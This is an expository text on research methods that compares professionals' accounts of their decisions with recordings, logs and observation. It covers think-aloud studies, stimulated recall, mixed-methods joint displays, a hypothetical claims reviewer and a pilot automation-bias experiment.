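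Observation can still narrow down the possible reasons. If the teacher avoided the subject only in classes where students had argued about it before, fear of conflict would be a plausible explanation. But he might be avoiding an argument deliberately or have got used to moving on when students went quiet.

A teacher can tell an interviewer what he considered including in a lesson but left out. Tavory notes that interviews are often the only way to learn about such rejected options. But all five of Small and Cook's problems apply to the answer, and intentionality bias is a particular danger. If asked why he left out apartheid, a teacher who never thought of it may reply that he wants young people to look to the future. The interviewer should therefore ask how he planned the lesson before mentioning apartheid, and ask to see his notes.

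A draft with the topic crossed out would show that the teacher made a decision, so Small and Cook go slightly too far in saying that researchers need interviews to detect one. The draft would probably not give his reason, so the researcher has to rely on what he tells her. Watching more lessons would not satisfy Jerolmack and Khan's fifth step, because no observed act would confirm a private reason for leaving something out. She can check whether his reason fits the notes and the other lessons he taught. If there is no draft, and he first mentions having considered the topic after she brings it up, she cannot tell whether he decided anything.

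## Recording a decision and the account of it together

A researcher who had sat beside the teacher while he planned his lessons might have heard him consider apartheid and drop it, or noticed that it never came up. Researchers have several methods for collecting an account during a decision or soon afterwards, and they often record the decision as well so they can compare the two. This leaves less time for forgetting and invention, but the observer or the questions may change what the person does, an effect psychologists call reactivity.

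### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they do a task. They practise first, because most people start by explaining themselves to the listener instead of just voicing their thoughts. In *A Web-Based Interactive Tool to Reduce Childhood Obesity Risk*, a study of how children used a website, each child practised by turning up the volume on a tablet while talking. During the real task, the researcher says nothing except "keep on talking" when the person falls silent. In *Designing online species identification tools for biological recording*, the researchers also recorded the screen so they could match each remark to what the person was doing.

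In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) explained why it matters whether people just voice their thoughts or explain them. They assumed that people can report only what they are attending to, or what they attended to earlier and still remember. They distinguished three levels of report by how much extra work the speaker has to do.

| Level | What the speaker does | Predicted effect on the task |
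|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words or numbers already in mind | None |
| 2 | Puts an image or another wordless thought into words | Slower, but the same steps |
| 3 | Selects, explains or infers, for example by giving reasons | The steps themselves may change |

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report 315 and then 765, because she has to hold those numbers in mind, but she can't report how she knows that 3 and 4 make 7, because the answer comes straight from memory. For the same reason, a radiologist who recognises a fracture at a glance may be able to say only that it is there. Thinking aloud therefore recovers little of the automatic steps that the surgeons left out of their teaching.

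Ericsson and Simon cite a 1973 experiment by Karpf in which people had to work out which feature, such as size or colour, marked the correct letter in each pair. Forty people thought aloud and 20 worked in silence. The groups solved similar numbers of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer, as expected at the second level. Giving reasons, however, improved performance in a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. People told to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions than those who gave none, and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found that stating the reasons silently helped just as much, so the benefit probably came from having to find a reason rather than from speaking. A loan officer who has to justify each step to a researcher may likewise decide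 more carefully than she does alone.

In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the prediction in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Simply thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this pattern three decades earlier, though Ericsson worked on both the theory and the test.

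Double and Birney (2019) accept the average result in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* but point to an exception. In one experiment, older adults who thought aloud during Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, gained an average of 11 IQ points, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults did not gain, and talking made no difference on three other tasks. Nobody has established why. Thinking aloud can also change accuracy in simple addition and in choosing between gambles, so a researcher studying a new task should include a silent group for comparison.

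Equal accuracy doesn't prove that people think the same way aloud as in silence. A doctor might consider more possibilities aloud and still reach the same diagnosis. Ericsson and Simon had some evidence that the thinking is similar. Seven people who searched for logical proofs aloud tried much the same steps as 64 who had worked silently at Yale. But logic problems are already written in symbols, which are easy to say, so the result may not apply to other kinds of problems.

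Thinking aloud suits desk work, such as reading X-rays on a screen or, more recently, physicians' work on written cases with AI. It is hardly possible in front of a patient or during a negotiation. Silences are also hard to interpret. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning* notes that a long silence can mean that the task is taking all of someone's attention, or that it is so automatic that it needs hardly any.

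### Playing the recording back

When people cannot talk as they work, a researcher can use stimulated recall, which involves recording them, playing back an extract later and asking what they were thinking at that moment. This disturbs the work less than thinking aloud does, and because the recording shows what happened, the person only has to remember their thoughts.

In *A multi-perspective exploration of decision-making debriefing processes in an elite sailing team*, Orme, Crampton and Smith (2025) used it to study how British coaches and sailors discuss the sailors' decisions after a race. They collected audio recordings of 161 debriefs, involving nine coaches and 43 sailors, across three regattas in 2018. They interviewed all the coaches, 21 of the sailors and six other experts. Coaches and sailors first described how they usually ran a debrief. The interviewer then played them a clip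 from one of their own debriefs and asked what they had been thinking at the time and what they thought on hearing it now.

Asking these questions separately helps because a recording can prompt new opinions as well as memories. After hearing a clip, one sailor complained that "you're not actually getting anything from that". The remark shows the sailor's opinion of the recording, but it may not show what the sailor was thinking during the debrief.

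The team also compared the interviews with the whole set of recordings.

| In the interviews | In the recordings |
|---|---|
| Debriefs dwell on poor decisions | People went into the reasons for 75% of the poor decisions they raised and 41% of the good ones |
| Sailors should lead the debrief | Coaches led, or gave the answer before asking, in 30% of debriefs |
| Debriefs end by settling what to learn or do next | 34% of debriefs on the water and 58% of those off it ended this way |

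Orme and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot rely on perceptions alone, but their results show that the interviews were more accurate than this implies. Everyone interviewed was right about the emphasis on poor decisions. The view that sailors should lead is an ideal, and some sailors said that in practice the coach led. Sailors also said that debriefs often ended without a conclusion. An interviewer who spoke only to coaches might have been misled, but one who also spoke to sailors would have heard about most of the problems that the recordings confirmed.

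The recordings had weaknesses too. When the researcher was elsewhere, coaches often had to record themselves, and some debriefs went unrecorded. Orme and colleagues also sorted the recordings into themes drawn from the interviews. This made the comparison easy, but it could hide any habit that nobody had thought to mention in the interviews.

The main weakness of stimulated recall is that people can construct an explanation from the extract even if they do not remember their reasons. In the Swedish experiments with swapped photographs, people readily used the picture in front of them to justify a choice they had not made. A coach who hears himself recommend the left side of the course can think of a good reason on the spot. If he knows that the sailor lost the next race, he may also hear doubt in his voice.

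### Going back over a difficult case

Nobody can arrange to record a fire officer's hardest decision. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying commanders at fires for the US Army Research Institute. Their method, which Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, set out in detail, takes the expert through one real incident several times:

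1. The expert chooses an unusual incident in which their own decisions mattered, and tells the story without interruption.
2. The interviewer and the expert put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed or a different action was possible.
3. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, expected and wanted to achieve, and what else they considered.
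4. The interviewer changes the facts and asks what the expert would then have done, or where a beginner might have gone wrong.

The method produces a list of the cues that mattered, a diagram of how the expert's understanding developed and a classification of each decision. It grew out of the critical incident technique, in which people describe what they did in a particular event. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, explain that the newer method uses the event mainly to learn about the expert's thinking. Their example is a personnel director who has to reallocate resources when staff suddenly start working from home. An observer could see when she decided and what she did next, but not which cues she used or what earlier experience she drew on.

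Choosing an unusual incident probably helps the expert report it. Ericsson and Simon argue that people have more to report when they cannot handle a case automatically and have to think. But a commander's account of the worst fire of his career may be a poor guide to what he does at an ordinary one.

The interview is also retrospective, so the usual problems of memory apply. Going over the story repeatedly gives the expert more chances to remember a cue, but also more chances to fill a gap with what they assume must have happened. Klein and colleagues used such interviews to develop a model in which experts recognise a situation as a familiar type and act on the first workable option, without comparing alternatives. Commanders may well decide this way, but an option considered for two seconds and rejected is easy to forget. Radio recordings can confirm when a commander learned that the roof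 was sagging, but not that this was why he pulled his crew out.

### Asking during the work

An observer can also watch someone work and ask about a decision as soon as there is a pause. Orme's team did this with coaches during races, to understand the sailors' choices as they happened. The answer is about that one decision, and the person has had little time to forget the reasons or make them sound neater.

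However, asking professionals about one decision may affect the next. Ericsson and Simon warned that asking for a certain kind of information suggests that it is important, and that people may start attending to it so they have an answer ready. For example, if an observer asks a nurse about one patient's allergies, the nurse will probably check the next patient's.

Even a question that seems neutral can affect how people perform. In an experiment, Double and Birney had some older adults rate their confidence after each problem in a reasoning test. Doing so improved the scores of people who already thought they were good at reasoning and lowered the scores of those who did not. Asking junior doctors how sure they are may therefore help some and unsettle others.

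The wording of a question also affects how good the answer is as evidence. A doctor who is asked "Did you look at the kidney function?" can say yes without remembering whether she did. If she mentions kidney function when asked only what she was doing, that is better evidence that she considered it. An observer can save specific questions for the end of a shift, and can ask nothing about some cases to see whether the doctor handles them differently.

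### What observers and records miss

All these methods use the recording or the observer's notes as the standard for checking the account. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, examined how well cheaper measures could replace direct observation of clinicians. They found 15 reports from 11 studies, which compared direct observation of 717 clinicians with medical records, patients' reports or the clinicians' own reports. Their search ended in August 2004, so the review doesn't cover modern electronic records.

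Written records missed much of what was said. In a British study by Wilson and McDonald, general practitioners' notes mentioned smoking in only 31% of the consultations in which an audio recording showed that the doctor had raised it. The figure was 29% for alcohol and 83% for measuring blood pressure. The notes seldom mentioned anything that was not on the recording. A researcher using notes alone would have concluded that these doctors hardly ever discussed drinking, and would have doubted any doctor who said otherwise. Patients reported about three quarters of the conversations about smoking and alcohol.

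Hrisos and colleagues judged the evidence on clinicians' own reports inconclusive, partly because none of the studies had analysed them suitably. One of those studies suggests, though, that doctors report fairly well on a specific act they have just performed. Gerbert and colleagues compared three sources on which drugs doctors had prescribed for chronic lung disease with video recordings of 197 consultations. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, the doctors' own reports in an interview straight afterwards scored 0.67, their records 0.54 and their patients 0.50.

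Averages can make self-reports look more accurate than they are. Rethans and van Boven gave 25 Dutch general practitioners a written case of a urinary infection, two months after an actor had visited each of them with the same complaint. They listed an average of 9.9 actions on paper, compared with the 10.0 they had taken with the actor. But on paper they listed too few of the essential actions and too many of the less important ones, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

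Recordings miss things too. The audio recordings in the British study missed some blood pressure readings that doctors had taken without comment and correctly written down. In another study, video captured a median of only 48% of the content of consultations, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the action. Scorers also have to decide what counts, and in the eight reports that measured whether two scorers agreed, agreement ranged from 0.39 to a perfect 1.00. A scorer can easily see whether a doctor ordered a test, but has to judge whether a passing remark about cigarettes was advice.

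Observers usually see few cases. In the hand hygiene study, they watched each nurse for two hours or until she had ten reasons to clean her hands. If each occasion were like a coin toss, a nurse who cleans her hands half the time would have about a one in three chance of scoring 30% or less, or 70% or more, over ten occasions. Nurses' own estimates correlated at only 0.21 with what the observers saw, but even perfect estimates would not have matched such small samples closely.

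Being watched can also change behaviour, for better or worse. Orme and colleagues argue that the sailing coaches were probably showing their best practice, so any faults in the recordings would be more convincing. They admit that an observer might also have made people nervous and spoiled a good debrief. Some medical researchers avoid the problem by sending doctors trained actors who play a patient with a set complaint. In the three reports that checked, doctors spotted only about 3% of the actors. But actors cannot fake some conditions, such as a broken leg, and their visits show only how doctors treat strangers.

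Software logs cover far more cases than any observer could, without anyone in the room, but they record only clicks. A log can show that a doctor opened a blood test at 10:42 and closed it 50 seconds later, but not whether she read it or answered the phone. If a colleague read the result out to her, the log has no record of that. Because each source has different gaps, some researchers plan from the start to combine several.

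### When the gap depends on the person

Self-reports would still be useful if every professional exaggerated by the same amount, because researchers could subtract the excess, and comparisons between groups would be right even without the correction. In *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, Schriger, Marcus and colleagues (2024) tested whether therapists exaggerate by the same amount, using 36 therapists who treated young people at 19 community agencies around Philadelphia. The therapists recorded 100 sessions, each with a different client. Trained coders listened to every session and rated the use of 12 techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Within about two days of each session, the therapists rated their own use of the same techniques in those sessions on the same scale.

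Therapists typically reported using seven techniques in a session, and coders typically heard three. The two measures also differed on which therapists used more, which was a more serious problem. For each additional year of experience, therapists reported 0.12 more techniques, while coders heard 0.05 fewer. An agency that relied on self-reports, even after subtracting four techniques from each, would send its newer therapists for extra training, when the recordings suggest that more experienced therapists use less CBT.

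Schriger and colleagues suggest that experienced therapists may be more inclined to report what their health system values. These therapists may also use the names of techniques more loosely, as the Dutch consultants perhaps did with "shared" decisions. Using fewer techniques does not necessarily mean worse therapy, since a good session may concentrate on one.

The result needs repeating with more people, because a few very experienced therapists could skew the trend in a group of 36. Half had ten years' experience or less, but at least one had 60. The other comparisons are less striking. Therapists with more clients reported using CBT less intensively, and the recordings showed no such pattern, but the two estimates did not differ significantly. Having attended a CBT training programme predicted neither measure, and Schriger and colleagues describe this as a lack of alignment too, although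 the two measures agree.

The sessions came from a larger trial that also tested two other ways for therapists to report what they had done. Some therapists acted it out in a role play, and their scores did not differ significantly from the coders' ratings. Others answered an interviewer's questions with the client's chart at hand, a simple form of stimulated recall, and their scores were much like those from the role plays. Of the three methods, self-rating forms gave results furthest from the recordings.

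## Mixed-methods designs and how they handle disagreement

Schriger's team could only suggest why experienced therapists reported more CBT than coders heard. Explaining such a gap usually requires interviews as well as measurements. In a mixed-methods design, researchers plan from the start to combine qualitative evidence, such as interviews, with quantitative evidence, such as counts from a log, on one question. Hawkins, Jeong and Sim (2025), in *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods*, call a study "multimethod" if it collects both kinds of evidence but does not combine them.

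A hypothetical claims reviewer at an insurance company uses software that reads each claim and recommends how much to pay. She accepts or rejects each recommendation. She says she opens the source file, which holds the claimant's original documents, before she accepts. The software logs every file she opens.

### Three basic designs

Fetters, Curry and Creswell (2013), in *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs*, describe three basic designs.

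In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of evidence over roughly the same period, usually analyse them separately, and then compare the results. For example, one researcher interviews the reviewer in March while another counts her file openings in that month's log. If the interviewer hasn't seen the counts, he cannot steer her answers towards them. This design is good for finding out whether her account differs from the log and which of her claims are affected, but it is poorly suited to explaining the difference, because the interviews may be over by the time anyone notices it.

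Researchers using an explanatory sequential design analyze quantitative data first and then interview people about the results. They would see in the log that the reviewer often accepts recommendations without opening the file, and ask her about some of those claims. They may learn her reasons, but she may also adjust her account to fit what she now knows they counted.

In an exploratory sequential design, researchers interview professionals first and then measure what they mentioned. Researchers can check whether a stated rule holds over hundreds of cases, and may hear about cues that no analyst would have thought to look for. But they are likely to miss any habit that nobody mentions.

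Fetters and colleagues describe a study of why death rates after heart attacks differ between American hospitals. The researchers chose 11 hospitals that ranked in the top or bottom 5% two years running, and interviewed 158 of their staff. They used the interviews to form hypotheses, which they tested in a survey of 537 hospitals. Death rates were 0.84 percentage points lower where clinicians were free to solve problems creatively. The interviews alone could not have established this, since staff at a successful hospital are likely to praise its culture anyway. But the survey also relied on hospitals' reports about themselves, so only the death rates were independent of self-report.

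Requiring two years of extreme results made it less likely that the team had picked hospitals with one lucky year. A researcher who picks interviewees because their logs look odd should take the same precaution.

### Whether to interview or observe first

An interview can change the behaviour that researchers measure afterwards. A reviewer who tells an interviewer that she always opens the source file may open more files for the next few weeks. The log of her activity would then match her account partly because the interview had changed what she did.

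Observing people first can affect both their behaviour and the later interview. In *Shared decision making in consultations for hypertension*, patients and clinicians knew the researchers were interested in choices. The researchers thought this might have changed how clinicians behaved, but they still observed little shared decision making. An interviewer who has already studied someone's log may unintentionally ask leading questions.

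The order of methods matters even when people only answer questions. *Understanding divergence of quantitative and qualitative data (or results) in mixed methods* (Pluye, Grad and colleagues, 2009) discusses a 2003 study by Cox of 55 patients in early trials of cancer drugs. The patients' scores on quality-of-life questionnaires did not change significantly over time, but in interviews they described the emotional and social effects of taking part. Cox suggested that patients might have rated their lives more accurately after talking about them. That is plausible, but a long conversation about hardship could also make people rate their lives as worse than they normally feel. The patients filled in the questionnaires before the interviews, so the study cannot distinguish between these two effects.

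Software logs can help with part of this problem. A researcher can take the log from before the reviewer had heard of the study, interview her, and then collect another month of logs. If she opens far more files in the second log, the interview may have changed what she does. With a team of reviewers, the researcher could interview a random half at the start and compare them with the rest. To keep the logs from influencing the interviews, someone who has not seen them should collect each reviewer's general account before anyone mentions the logs to her.

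### Building a joint display

Integration starts before data collection, when researchers match each claim to a measure. Hawkins and colleagues, who studied bullying and incivility among Australian nurses, drew up a table that listed each research question beside the survey items and interview questions that addressed it. For the question about what respectful behaviour looks like, the survey column reads "not applicable", so they knew from the start that only the interviews could answer it.

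After the analysis, researchers build a joint display, a table that sets interview findings beside behavioural or other quantitative findings. Hawkins and colleagues began with two columns of results, grouped the findings by concept, and labelled each group as confirmation, expansion or discordance. In their survey of 130 nurses, 31% reported being bullied and 46% reported incivility. In the interviews, nurses at every level described such behaviour, and some added that wards were like "tribes" and slow to accept newcomers. The two sources agreed, but both relied on nurses' own reports, so the agreement does not show how much bullying an observer would have seen.

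The most detailed procedure for labelling such a table is the triangulation protocol. Farmer, Robinson and colleagues (2006) developed it in *Developing and Implementing a Triangulation Protocol for Qualitative Health Research* to compare interviews with documents in a Canadian project on heart health. O'Cathain, Murphy and Nicholl (2010), in *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies*, recommend it for mixed-methods studies too. In the version in *Table 4 Triangulation protocol*, from a study of older people's medicines, researchers compare first the meaning and prominence of a theme, and second the examples that illustrate it. They code a pair of findings as agreement if both match, partial agreement if only one does, and dissonance if neither does. They code silence if only one source covers the theme.

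These rules need adapting for logs. "Prominence" can mean the number of people who mention a theme, and a log has no equivalent. For the claims reviewer, a researcher could decide in advance that "always" means at least 95% of cases, and code each claim accordingly. She accepted 400 of the 440 recommendations she handled in the period.

| In the interview | In the log | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the software's summary first." | Summary first in 430 of 440 cases | Agreement |
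| "I reject about one in ten, mostly for missing documents." | 40 of 440 rejected, 8 of them for missing documents | Partial agreement |
| "I open the source file before I accept." | File opened in 150 of 400 accepted cases | Divergence |
| "I think about what a refusal would do to the family." | No possible measure | Silence |
| Nothing about the time of day | Decisions twice as fast after 4 p.m. | Silence |

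O'Cathain and colleagues value the code for silence because it can draw attention to something unexpected. The silence about families was to be expected, but the silence about late afternoons is something new that the interviewer can ask about. Neither silence is evidence that the reviewer was dishonest.

After coding, the researchers judge how well the two sources agree overall, summarise what each contributed, compare their own codings and show the results to the wider team. Going back to the participants also helps, because the reviewer may know that some claims arrive on paper and never produce a file opening. She should discuss a few particular claims before she sees the totals, so that she remembers cases instead of explaining a statistic. Pluye and colleagues, for example, showed the themes from their interviews with doctors to two of the participants, who agreed with the themes. Their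 agreement is weaker evidence than a correction would have been, since people often agree out of politeness.

### Tracing a disagreement through both sources

O'Cathain and colleagues describe another technique, "following a thread", in which researchers take a theme from one source and pursue it through the others. In their example, Joy Adamson and her team interviewed 22 people about when they sought medical help and surveyed 911 people. Interviewees talked about not wasting the health service's time, so the team expected survey respondents who thought that people misused services to be less willing to seek help for a set of described symptoms, but they were just as willing as the others.

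The team went back to the interviews and saw that people had been complaining about other patients, not themselves, and that interviewees considered anxiety a good reason to see a doctor. Anxiety about the symptoms did predict help-seeking in the survey. This second explanation deserves some trust because it came from the interviews and the survey could have contradicted it. But it was the second hypothesis the team had tested on the same respondents, and the survey asked about imagined symptoms, without any check on who went to the doctor.

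A mixed-methods matrix is a joint display with one row for each person, team or organisation, which lets researchers find individual cases that contradict a general claim. O'Cathain and colleagues used one to study mixed-methods researchers, combining interviews with 20 researchers and publication records for the 21 studies they had worked on. Interviewees said that a team needed experienced qualitative researchers to get its qualitative findings published. Two of the studies in the matrix showed that such experience was neither necessary nor sufficient. O'Cathain and colleagues could easily have missed this if they had compared only interview themes with average publication rates.

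### Four responses to divergence

Researchers do not always pursue conflicting findings. Pluye and colleagues cite a review of 48 English studies of health services, six of which did not explore findings that seemed to conflict. They also draw on textbooks and earlier reviews to identify four possible responses to a disagreement, all of which require researchers to assess the quality of both sources first.

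**Reconciliation** means finding a plausible interpretation that fits both sets of results, sometimes after reanalysing the data. In a German study of careers in the former East Germany, survey data from 551 academics suggested that the state had controlled people's career paths very effectively. Interviews with 21 of them showed that resourceful people had often arranged their own careers. The researchers concluded that the state employment bureau had given official approval to people's own choices more than it had distributed jobs.

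In **initiation**, researchers use the disagreement to form a new question, then collect more data to answer it. Reconciliation needs no new data, which makes it less work but also easier to get wrong.

**Bracketing** means reporting the two results as the ends of a plausible range. If the claims reviewer reads an unknown number of documents on paper, she may have checked anywhere from 37.5% of the claims she accepted (the share in the log) to all of them. This range reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to be much use to her manager.

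**Exclusion** means dropping one source, for example because a software fault left openings out of the log. Researchers need evidence of the fault other than the disagreement itself, because otherwise they could discard whichever result they dislike.

Pluye and colleagues found nine published studies that focused on such divergence. Five reconciled the findings, three started new inquiries and one used bracketing. None excluded a source, perhaps because researchers find exclusion hard to justify and journals seldom publish studies that do it.

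Pluye and colleagues also warn against forced reconciliation, and an exercise they ran shows how easily it can happen. In a small study, they had given family doctors a medical search tool on a handheld computer. Two of the doctors rated electronic resources as their second most important source of information before and after, but in interviews one reported using the tool almost daily and the other only a little. The researchers' explanation was that both already used electronic resources, and only one had found a use for another.

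The researchers then gave the same evidence to two teachers and four pairs of students. For each doctor, three of the six accepted that the interview and the questionnaire diverged, and three did not. One pair wanted to exclude the interview with the doctor who used the tool little, as contradictory. Another pair and a teacher decided that his use was "moderate", which removed the disagreement. A log of his searches would have been a better measure of how much he used it, but the researchers could not track use in 2001.

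### Welfare advice in Newcastle

*Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial that is a good example of initiation. An adviser visited people over 60 at home and helped them to claim benefits they were entitled to. The team's way of investigating a conflict also applies to comparisons of professionals' accounts with their observed behaviour, although the 126 participants in this trial were pensioners and both sources consisted of their own answers.

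Half the sample received advice immediately and the control group received it six months later. At six months, standard questionnaires showed almost no difference between the groups in health or social life, and only a small improvement in financial vulnerability. The team also interviewed 25 participants, 14 of whom had gained between £10 and £100 a week. These people, however, described large benefits, such as better food, affordable transport and "peace of mind".

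Moffatt and colleagues explored the conflict in six ways:

1. They considered whether the two methods were asking different questions.
2. They looked for weaknesses in each. The trial was too small to detect any but large effects, and 14% of those entitled to money had not received any by the first follow-up after their assessment.
3. They checked whether the interviewees were unusual. They were slightly older and more often ill, but had similar scores for health and mood at the start.
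4. They collected more data after two years, and asked all 35 people who had gained money or other help what they had used it for. The answers resembled those in the first interviews.
5. They checked whether the advice had worked as planned. Some interviewees had mentioned earlier benefits, and the trial data confirmed that 75 of the 126 had already been receiving some.
6. They compared the outcomes that each method covered. The questionnaires did not measure things that interviewees valued, such as being able to pay for help at home.

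They blame the conflict largely on this last mismatch, which probably explains much of it, though not necessarily all. People who are grateful to a helpful visitor may exaggerate what the visit did for them, especially when asked about its impact. The later data cannot rule this out, because by then the control group had received the advice too. The two sources did agree on physical health. The questionnaires showed no improvement, and the interviewees had never expected money to cure their illnesses.

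### Shared decisions in Cardiff

In *Ability of observer and self-report measures to capture shared decision-making*, Williams, Edwards and colleagues (2019) compared professionals' answers with recordings of their work. They studied a breast cancer team, whose patients were choosing between operations, and a group of kidney nurses, whose patients were choosing between types of dialysis. Both teams had trained in shared decision making. After each consultation, clinicians and patients answered "yes", "unsure" or "no" to three questions about whether they had discussed the options, their risks and benefits, and what mattered to the patient. Two raters scored recordings of the consultations on OPTION5, the scale that Driever's team used with Dutch consultants.

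Nearly everyone answered yes to every question. The average OPTION5 score was 82.8 for the breast cancer team and 66.5 for the kidney nurses, far above the Dutch average but short of the maximum. Williams and colleagues call this difference between the answers and the scores a mismatch, but it is a weak one, because a clinician can truthfully say that she discussed the risks even if she did it imperfectly. When the researchers examined the consultations that received the few negative answers, they found little detailed discussion of risks, often because a patient was distressed or had already made a firm choice.

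After listening to the recordings, Williams and colleagues concluded that the kidney nurses were no worse at sharing decisions than the other team, despite their lower scores. Many kidney patients would not need dialysis for months, so there was no decision yet in which a nurse could include their preferences. Clinicians had also explained some choices by telephone before the recorded visit. Both teams scored lowest on offering support because the scale counts only support offered in words, so raters could not credit a nurse for showing it by spending an hour and a half explaining the options. That last point is debatable, since a patient might still have liked to hear the offer.

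So both the observers' scale and the clinicians' answers had gaps, and the researchers found them only by examining the consultations in a third way. But they did not interview the clinicians, who might have explained why they left something out.

Different scales can make a gap look larger than it is. *Shared decision making in pharmacotherapy decisions, perceived by patients with bipolar disorder* (Verwijmeren and Grootens, 2018) reports average scores of 34.6 for observed involvement in 81 psychiatric consultations and 77.5 for involvement as the patients experienced it. Both scores are out of 100 but come from different questionnaires, so the 43-point difference doesn't measure how far the patients overestimated their involvement.

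### The claims reviewer's missing condition

The claims reviewer's log doesn't have this problem of scales, because she described an act that the software records. Splitting the 400 accepted recommendations by claim size makes the log easier to interpret.

| Claims | Accepted | File opened first | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Low value | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| All | 400 | 150 | 37.5% |

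She seems to have left a condition out of her rule, which should have been roughly "I open the source file if the claim is large." Her stated rule correctly predicts what she did in 150 cases, or 37.5%. The repaired rule correctly predicts 330 cases, or 82.5%: the 90 large claims for which she opened the file and the 240 small ones for which she did not. For comparison, predicting that she never opens a file would be right 62.5% of the time.

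The repair doesn't make her original statement true. If the interviewer asked about exceptions and she said there were none, she was wrong about most of the small claims, and a manager who relied on her word would believe that someone had checked 240 claims that she accepted unopened. If nobody asked, she may have been thinking only of large claims. The evidence that she knew the rule all along would be much stronger if she mentioned claim size before anyone showed her the table.

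Some of the conditions professionals leave out of their rules are too complicated to add as a single threshold. *Unstated factors in orthopaedic decision-making*, a study of decisions about joint replacement, found that roles and communication between surgeon and patient subtly influenced the outcome, in ways that differed from case to case and that existing guidance does not describe.

Even the reviewer's simple repair needs testing on new cases, because the researcher found it by searching the old ones. Suppose he had tried 20 unrelated conditions, such as the weekday or the claimant's region, and none of them affected the reviewer's decisions. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one would appear to matter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A difference as large as 90% against 20% is not that kind of fluke, but the researcher may have misidentified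 its cause. Perhaps the software marks some recommendations as uncertain, mostly for large claims, and the reviewer opens a file whenever she sees the mark.

He could also explain away every case that still doesn't fit the rule. The ten large claims she didn't open might have come from a garage she trusts, and the 60 small ones she did open might have had unusual dates. With enough exceptions added, the rule would fit all 400 cases but might still predict the next one badly.

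He should therefore write down the repaired rule, including the exact sum that makes a claim "large", before looking at new claims. If 50 of the next 100 accepted claims are large, the pattern in the table predicts 55 openings, 45 among the large claims and 10 among the small ones. Her overall rate of 37.5% would predict only 37 or 38. To tell whether size or the software's mark is responsible, he needs large claims without the mark and small claims with it. He should also test each reviewer separately, because pooling could produce the same table if one reviewer handles large claims and always opens the file while another handles small claims and seldom does.

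### Whether interviews and observation can correct each other

Some researchers would object to using one method to check another. Moffatt and colleagues argue that this works only if both methods examine the same problem, whereas interviews and trials address different questions and rest on different ideas of how to study social life. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service*, a trial whose interviews gave more positive results than its measurements, follows them in treating the two sets of findings as complementary rather than as confirmation of each other. On this view, a claims reviewer who says that she opens every file may be expressing her idea of responsible work, and a count of clicks cannot show that idea to be wrong.

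The objection holds for some of what she says. The researcher cannot use a log to correct her account of what responsibility means to her, and her explanation of why she trusts the software on small claims may remain uncertain however many files they count. *Beyond integration* also warns against treating agreement as a better result than disagreement, because a discrepancy can reveal differences in timing, context or measurement that neither source would show alone.

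But "I open the source file before I accept" also states a fact about her work, and the log can show if she is wrong. She can correct the log too, for example by explaining that a colleague opened some of the files and read them out to her. Moffatt and colleagues made this kind of correction when they learned from the interviews that more participants than they expected had claimed benefits before, and then used the trial's data to count them. Their interviews and questionnaires asked different questions overall, but both covered previous claims.

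## Decision aids in cockpits, hospitals and public agencies

The claims reviewer who accepted 250 recommendations without opening a file is a made-up example, but pilots, doctors and officials have worked with similar software for decades. These decision aids give professionals an alert, score, recommendation or draft to use in deciding. They also give researchers an unusually good way to compare what professionals say with what they do, because researchers know what the software displayed and can make its output wrong on purpose. Researchers can then see who follows the bad advice, check what else those people looked at, and ask them about it.

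### A fire that was not there

In a study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick tested 25 airline pilots who flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, the researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

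Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire after the flight, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

One false alert per pilot would normally be too little to test a general rule, but nearly all the pilots broke this one, which would not have happened if they broke it only now and then. The timing of the questionnaire is a bigger weakness. The pilots stated the rule after the flight, when some may have begun to suspect that the fire was false, and the question of whether one message is sufficient was somewhat leading. Asking them before the flight would have avoided this, but it might also have made them more careful.

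Some pilots also remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed, presumably because real engine fires usually set off several. A pilot who believed he had seen a second sign could sincerely say he had followed his rule. The questionnaire does not show when he came to believe this. If he thought he saw the sign at the time, he followed his rule but misperceived the evidence. If the memory formed later, he broke his rule by shutting down the engine on the message alone.

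Other things the pilots said about themselves were more accurate. Making some of them formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and pilots who knew they had checked carefully may have been more likely to say they felt accountable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites the study for the finding that more experienced pilots made more omission errors, which means they missed more problems that the automation failed to report.

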